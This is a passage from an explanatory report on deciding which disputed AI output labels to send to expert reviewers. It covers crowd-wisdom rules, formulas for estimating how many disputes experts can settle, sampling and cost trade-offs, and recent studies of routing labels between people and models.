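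A shortage of grades can't explain the gap between the two studies, because most of the retinal photographs had no more grades than the HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that a photograph's difficulty may be easier for a model to detect than whatever makes a written answer contentious. The methods also differed, with Raghu and colleagues using a network trained on the retinal photographs and the HealthBench study fitting simple classifiers to general-purpose embeddings. A model trained on many medical answers with expert grades might do better.

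The HealthBench physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. But the researchers measured quality from the same physicians' grades, so a developer couldn't use this pattern to decide which answers to send to physicians.

### Answers more popular than raters expected

Some disputes may not need an outside expert, because a few people in the crowd already know the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find that knowledge by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. The "surprisingly popular" rule then chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

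In their best-known example, people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, because it is a large and historic city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect to be outvoted. Fewer people therefore say yes than predicted, so the rule picks "no".

The table shows two idealized cases from the paper. The other question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and the correct answer is yes.

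| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" vote that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" vote that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

For Philadelphia, the average prediction is ⅔ × 86% + ⅓ × 71%, or about 81%. The actual vote is 67%, so "yes" is less popular than people predicted. The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no rule that uses only those figures can get both right.

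Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including questions about state capitals, skin lesions that dermatologists judged as benign or malignant, and artworks that professionals and laypeople priced. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals.

The art results show that a majority of experts can be less accurate than one expert. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional may have allowed for expensive works being rare, in which case the vote counted that allowance once per person. Under the surprisingly popular rule, a work needed about 25% of the votes, instead of 50%, to count as expensive.

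The rule can miss an informed minority that doesn't realize it is a minority. Suppose 70 of 100 raters mark the methotrexate answer correct and expect 80% of people to do the same. The other 30 know about the weekly dose and mark it wrong. If they expect 75% of people to mark it correct, the average prediction for "correct" is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 75%, or 78.5%. The actual share, 70%, is lower, so the rule picks "wrong". But if the 30 think the weekly dose is common knowledge and expect only 20% of people to mark the answer correct, the average prediction falls to 62%, and the rule picks "correct".

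The surprisingly popular rule also fails when raters have no idea what others think. If they all predict an even split, the surprisingly popular answer is just the majority answer, as the economist Aurélien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*. Predictions were close to even in a general knowledge test with workers from Mechanical Turk, the kind of marketplace where developers often recruit raters. Average predictions fell between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other tests, and the rule reduced errors by only 14%.

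A small crowd may contain nobody who knows the answer. If one person in 50 knows it, there is about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of ten randomly chosen raters do.

The rule picks an answer even when a question has no correct answer. If raters expect 60% of people to prefer the warm condolence letter and only 50% do, the formal letter is surprisingly popular, but only because raters misjudged one another's tastes. A large gap between votes and predictions might still help identify disputes that an expert could settle, but Prelec and colleagues tested only whether the rule found the right answer.

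*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to combine answers from several language models. It uses the other models' answers to estimate how likely each model is to give a certain answer, instead of asking the models for predictions. It then chooses the answer that appears more often than estimated. These estimates normally require the models' answers to many other questions, whereas the original rule needs only one question. If all the models had learned the same wrong dose, there would be no informed minority for the method to find.

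### Asking for reasons

Raters could also say why they expect others to disagree. Before seeing other votes, a rater might mark an item "needs specialist knowledge", "leaves out something important" or "matter of taste". A developer could then send the items that need specialist knowledge to an expert and add context to those that leave something out.

People can only report gaps in their knowledge that they notice. The ten raters who accept the nosebleed advice would see no reason for anyone to disagree. When people do notice a gap, their report may be informative. Schaekermann and colleagues found weak evidence that crowdworkers who doubted their own expertise were more often wrong when they agreed.

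The largest body of evidence comes from the physicians' tags for missing information in HealthBench. The disagreement rates that Borgohain and Mariathas report for tagged and untagged cases imply an AUC of about 0.61, slightly better than the 0.58 they got from word count and similar features, though on a smaller set of cases. But physicians supplied both the tags and the grades, so the result doesn't show that laypeople can tell when a question is beyond them. When a tag marks information as missing, the developer should try to supply it before paying for more opinions.

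Experts may agree on an item that seems likely to divide laypeople. Sommerauer and colleagues agreed with each other on most of the statements where they expected lay workers to disagree.

A developer could test lay raters' reasons by collecting them for a few hundred contested items and having two experts label each item independently. Suppose the experts agree on 80% of the items that raters marked "needs specialist knowledge" and on 50% of the others. For a choice between two labels, the earlier formula, *r* = 2*a* − 1, gives a resolvable share of 60% for the marked items and zero for the rest. With 100 marked items, the margin of error on the 60% would be about 16 percentage points, so even a small test could show whether the reasons are useful. The developer could use the same expert labels to test the other signals.

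## Deciding which contested outputs to escalate

A developer who pays two experts to label a few hundred contested items learns whether the lay raters' reasons are useful and roughly how many disputes experts can settle in each group of items. The estimates for each group help her decide where to spend the rest of her budget.

### Sampling each group

Suppose lay raters have split over 10,000 AI outputs, and the developer can't afford to have an expert review each one. She can group the outputs by subject and by the reason raters gave for expecting disagreement. Medical answers marked "needs specialist knowledge" would be in a different group from those marked "matter of taste", because a single average for medicine would hide any difference between them. She then draws a random sample from each group and has two experts in the subject label each sampled output without seeing the crowd's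 votes or each other's labels.

If she sent the experts only the strangest questions instead of a random sample, their agreement on those questions wouldn't represent the rest of the group. The number of expert labels needed depends on both the number of groups and the sample size. With ten groups and two labels per output, sampling 200 outputs from each group takes 4,000 labels, while sampling 50 takes 1,000.

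### From agreement to a resolvable share

The earlier formula, *r* = 2*a* − 1, assumes that experts never slip on items they can settle. A slightly more realistic model, which is a rough working tool rather than an established method, has them label resolvable items correctly 95% of the time when there are two possible labels. On all other items, it assumes that experts divide evenly. Two experts then give a resolvable item the same label with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, because they may both be right or both be wrong. The share of all items on which they agree is

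*a* = 0.905*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*)

which gives

*r* = (*a* − 0.5) / 0.405

If the experts agree on 74% of a sample, *r* is 0.24 / 0.405, or about 0.6.

This estimate depends on the assumption that experts are right 95% of the time. With the same 74% agreement, the resolvable share would be 48% if experts were always right and 75% if they were right only 90% of the time. The developer can test the assumption by including some contested items with known answers, although those are probably easier than the rest.

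Experts may agree on a single item by luck. The table shows the probability that an item is resolvable when every expert asked has given it the same label.

| Experts who all agree | If *r* is 0.6 | If *r* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 84% | 46% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% |

In a group where experts can settle few disputes, most items on which two experts agree are therefore coincidences.

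The estimate for a whole group also has a wide margin of error, because dividing by 0.405 magnifies any error in the measured agreement by a factor of about 2.5.

| Items sampled | Pairs of experts who agree | Estimated resolvable share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 59% | 29% to 89% |
| 200 | 148 | 59% | 44% to 74% |

Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 450 items, but a developer who only wants to know which group to review first needs fewer. If the true shares are 0.6 in one group and 0.2 in another, a ranking based on samples of 50 will be correct about 95% of the time. She could start with 50 items per group and sample more only where the decision is close.

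### When experts share a bias

A larger sample doesn't help if experts lean the same way for reasons unrelated to the answer. Suppose experts can settle only 20% of a group, and on the other items 80% of experts favor one label out of professional habit. Two experts will agree on 68% of those other items (0.8² + 0.2²) and on 72.5% of the whole group. The formula gives a resolvable share of 56%, nearly three times the true figure. If experts could settle nothing, it would still give 44%.

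The nearest available measurement of shared error comes from AI models. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Experts who learned from the same textbooks may also share mistakes, but these figures don't measure how often.

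Recruiting the two experts from different schools or countries would expose some shared habits, as it did with Japanese and Western pathologists. The developer can also ask the experts for their reasons. If two editors both choose the formal letter but can say only that it reads better, their agreement doesn't make the item expert-resolvable.

### Where a review is worth most

When the crowd has split evenly and the developer knows nothing else about the item, her alternative to an expert is a coin flip. An expert raises the chance of a correct label from 50% to 95% on a resolvable item and adds nothing on the others. The average gain is therefore 0.45*r* correct labels per item, where *r* is the share of items that are resolvable. Reviewing 1,000 items would add 270 correct labels in a group where *r* is 0.6, but only 90 where *r* is 0.2. The crowd's votes have an entropy of 1 bit per item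 in both groups, so ranking items by entropy would not favor either group.

Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If *e* is the expert's accuracy on resolvable items, *b* is the accuracy of the best label she could get without an expert, and *v* is the cost of a wrong label, then

expected gain from one review = *r* × (*e* − *b*) × *v*

The table uses invented figures, with *e* at 0.95 and *b* at 0.5.

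| Group | Resolvable share | Cost of a wrong label | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 0.6 | $100 | $27 |
| Contract clauses | 0.2 | $500 | $45 |
| Tone of letters | 0 | $20 | $0 |

If a review costs $30, only the contract clauses are worth sending to experts, even though they can settle three times as many of the disputes over doses.

The coin flip is often too weak a baseline. If 90% of the resolvable answers with tied votes are wrong, the developer would be right 90% of the time, at no cost, by marking them all wrong. An expert would then add only 0.03 correct labels per item when *r* is 0.6. An AI model with 90% accuracy on those items would reduce an expert's value by the same amount.

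Once the developer has estimated a group's resolvable share, one expert per item is usually enough. The majority of three experts is right on 99.3% of resolvable items, so with *r* at 0.6, the second and third experts together add about 0.026 correct labels per item, roughly a tenth of what the first adds. She needs more than one expert per item when she has to know which items divide experts, for example to remove them from a benchmark.

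### Checking what the crowd agreed on

Reviewing only contested outputs would miss errors like the nosebleed advice. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for historical documents that works this way, accepting a label automatically when two AI models agree and sending only their disagreements to people. This is meant to work because independent errors rarely coincide. If each model misreads 10% of entries and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%, and they will give the same wrong answer even less often.

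Other tests of AI panels suggest that models make the same errors more often than this. In *ReviewMap* (2026), three models classified 470 comments from peer reviews of scientific papers. Their combined label differed from the human reference on 30 of the 69 comments they disagreed on and 17 of the 401 they agreed on. Checking only the disagreements would therefore have missed 36% of the mismatches. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, since the five human annotators were unanimous on only 75% of the comments. In *Beyond Agreement* (2026), eight models marked biomedical terms in text, and 90 of their 1,496 unanimous choices (6%) were wrong by the collection's standards.

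*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four answers came from a shared convention or rule of thumb. In one of these, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. Whether that is a mistake depends on which unit the question asked for, so an expert may need to check the question as well as the answer, even when the models all give the same "wrong" answer.

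Crowds of people can share mistakes too. Most items are usually uncontested, so even a small error rate among them can produce many errors. Suppose the developer has 90,000 unanimous outputs alongside her 10,000 contested ones, and 4% of the unanimous labels are wrong. That makes 3,600 errors, more than the 2,700 correct labels she would gain by having an expert review every contested output at an *r* of 0.6.

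She can't review all 90,000 items, but she can send a random sample from each subject to an expert. If the expert finds no errors in 100 items, the true error rate could still be about 3%. If the first-aid sample contains several errors, she can then review more of that subject, including advice nobody disputed.

A single expert's objection isn't enough to overturn a unanimous label. If 40 of 1,000 unanimous labels are wrong, an expert who is right 95% of the time will catch 38 of them but will also object to 48 correct labels, so more than half of the objections will be mistaken. If a second, equally accurate expert independently reviews the 86 disputed labels, both experts will reject about 36 wrong labels and only two or three correct ones.

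### What studies of routing have measured

Researchers have tested several ways of choosing which items to send for closer review. To show that a method finds disputes experts can settle, they would need at least two independent expert labels on each item it chooses, but most have measured something else.

Miranda and colleagues' router divides comparisons between people and an AI judge. It chooses the mix by predicting how well a reward model, a program trained to score answers, would perform after learning from the labels. This measures how useful the labels are for training, not whether a disagreement can be resolved, since a human label can help the reward model even if another person would disagree with it.

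Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on the idea and choose comparisons by expected gain instead of uncertainty. A small model gives a probability *p* that a user will prefer one answer, and three reference models give an average probability *μ*. The score for asking the user is the small model's expected squared error:

*s* = *μ*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *μ*)*p*²

If the small model gives each option 50%, *s* is 0.25 whatever probability the reference models give. If it gives one option 90% and the reference models give that option 10%, *s* is 0.73, so the second comparison should go to the user first, even though the small model is less uncertain about it.

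One setting gave priority to a chosen group of users and to users whose preferences the AI predicted badly. In that setting, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. The preferences were synthetic, and each user was the only authority on what they preferred. The result supports ranking by expected gain over ranking by entropy, but it does not show how often two experts would agree.

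In an earlier test, *Mix and Match*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) divided the work of judging the relevance of pages found by search engines between crowdworkers and official assessors. They used two collections, one from 2009 and one from 2014. Their first method used advance knowledge of which search topics caused the most disagreement between the two groups, and gave those topics to the assessors. The assessors had to make 55% of the judgments in the 2009 collection to produce a ranking of search engines acceptably close to the official one, but only 15% to 20% in the 2014 collection, where the crowd was more accurate.

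No real project could use this method as it stands, because knowing where the crowd and the assessors disagree requires both sets of labels. A practical version sent the assessors the pages that search engines had ranked highest, since these affect the scores most. It beat random selection on the 2014 collection but not consistently on the 2009 one.

The test measured how hard a topic was for the crowd, not resolvability, because the standard was a single official label for each page.

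#### Experts on cases that divide AI models

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between AI models to choose what experts should look at. Two education researchers had spent six months labeling what math tutors did in each message, such as giving a hint or praising effort. They had 29 labels, plus "none", and gradually improved the codebook that defined them. He, Zhou and colleagues had six models from different companies apply the earliest version of the codebook to 6,595 new messages, then tried three ways of using the experts' time to improve that version.

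In the most successful method, the experts saw messages on which the models disagreed, but not the models' answers. They chose a label for each message and explained why. Each expert did this for 60 messages, which took about 2.8 hours. Another AI model used their labels and reasons to rewrite the codebook. The six models then applied each version of the codebook to 4,032 other messages that the experts had already labeled.

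| Codebook | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by AI without expert input | 53.1% |
| AI rewrite after experts answered questions about the labels (best version) | 60.5% |
| AI rewrite after experts labeled disputed messages and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |

Experts supplied information the AI lacked, since it could only guess where they would put the boundary when a message fell between two labels. Their input brought the largest improvement on the labels the models had disagreed about most.

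However, the three hours came after the experts had spent an estimated 300 hours each on the original project, so they already knew the data well. He and colleagues also didn't have the experts label and explain a random set of messages for comparison, so their reasons may have helped regardless of which messages they explained.

The study measured how difficult messages were, not whether experts could settle them. In a separate check on 825 early messages, the models were less accurate where they disagreed more. But each of the 120 disputed messages went to only one expert. A second expert would probably have disagreed with many of those labels, since the two experts had initially disagreed on 336 of the 825 early messages (41%). He and colleagues tried to settle those 336 by having two copies of an AI model argue for the experts' original labels. The result matched the experts' eventual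 consensus on 52.1% of the messages at best, about what picking one of the two labels at random would achieve if the consensus was usually one of them.

#### A direct measurement

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, come closest to measuring resolvability. They had 13 AI models classify texts from political science studies. For each of two studies, they also had specialists with doctorates independently label the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. Two specialists labeled texts from a study of climate speeches at the United Nations, and three labeled texts from a study of World Bank loans.

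| How often two labels matched | Models agreed most | Models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Two crowdworkers | 60.4% | 65.6% |
| A specialist and a model | 89.5% | 56.4% |

With the formula above, 60% agreement gives a resolvable share of about 25%. For the texts on which the models agreed, the formula gives slightly more than 100%, which means specialists made mistakes less often than the assumed 5% of the time. Each column has only 20 texts, so the true share behind the 25% estimate could be anywhere from zero to about three quarters.

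The crowd's agreement barely differed between the columns, so it would have been a poor predictor of where the specialists agreed. Across all 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, however, crowdworkers disagreed more on texts the models disagreed on, so the pattern in these two studies may be partly due to chance.

Model disagreement may be a poor guide to which outputs a developer should escalate. Where the models disagreed, the specialists often did too, so paying for a specialist's label would settle little. Where the models agreed, specialists could settle most of the crowd's disputes, but the models' label matched a specialist's almost as often as another specialist's did. In both cases, an expert adds less than a comparison with a coin flip suggests. Experts are most valuable where the models agree on a wrong answer, as they might about a drug dose, and a developer would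 find those cases only by having experts check a sample of the outputs on which the models agree. Such cases may be more common outside political text classification, which probably requires fewer obscure facts than medicine does.

### When escalation fails

Low agreement between experts can have several causes, and the labels alone don't distinguish them. The experts' comments and a small follow-up test can help tell them apart.

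| Problem | What the developer is likely to see | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| The item divides experts | Both are sure and give different reasons | Stop escalating the group, or accept both answers |
| The instructions are unclear | Experts ask what a label covers | Rewrite the instructions and test them again |
| The specialty is wrong | Experts are unsure, but people from another field agree | Send a new sample to the other field |
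| Context is missing | Experts name the same missing fact | Supply the fact, or change the question |

Experts may split on half of what they receive, as MultiPref's experts did. Before concluding that experts are divided on an item, the developer should check whether their labels really conflict. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an adjudicator sorted disagreements over patients' records into five types. Only some disagreements were about what a doctor should do. Others included answers that meant the same thing, correct answers that differed in how much detail they gave, and questions that allowed more than one defensible interpretation.

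Clearer instructions can settle disputes that seem to come from differences between experts. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their tasks, deciding whether advice to an American president discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among their three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale like kappa's. The coders were the researchers themselves, who had written the new rules and already seen the texts. But most of the recent AI models also agreed more with the coders under the new rules, which the coders' memory of the texts can't fully explain.

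Choosing the wrong specialty makes a group of resolvable disputes look unresolvable. Suppose pharmacists could settle every dispute in a group, but the developer sends the sample to physiotherapists, who are right 65% of the time. Two physiotherapists will agree on 54.5% of the items, and the formula will give a resolvable share of 11%. The developer might then stop escalating the group that would benefit most. Sending 50 of the same items to pharmacists would probably reveal the mistake, since they would agree on about 90%.

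No choice of expert helps when context is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians disagreed roughly twice as often on HealthBench cases with missing information as on the others. If two pharmacists judge the methotrexate answer without knowing the diagnosis, and both guess it from the drug's most common use, they may agree, and the formula will count the item as resolvable.

The form that experts fill in should therefore let them say that they can't tell without a particular fact. *AcuityBench* (2026) used a similar prompt to adjudicate 217 cases on which emergency physicians had disagreed about how urgently a patient needed care. The adjudicator had to state what separated the competing labels and what information would resolve the disagreement. If several experts name the same missing fact, such as a child's weight, the developer can have the chatbot ask for it.
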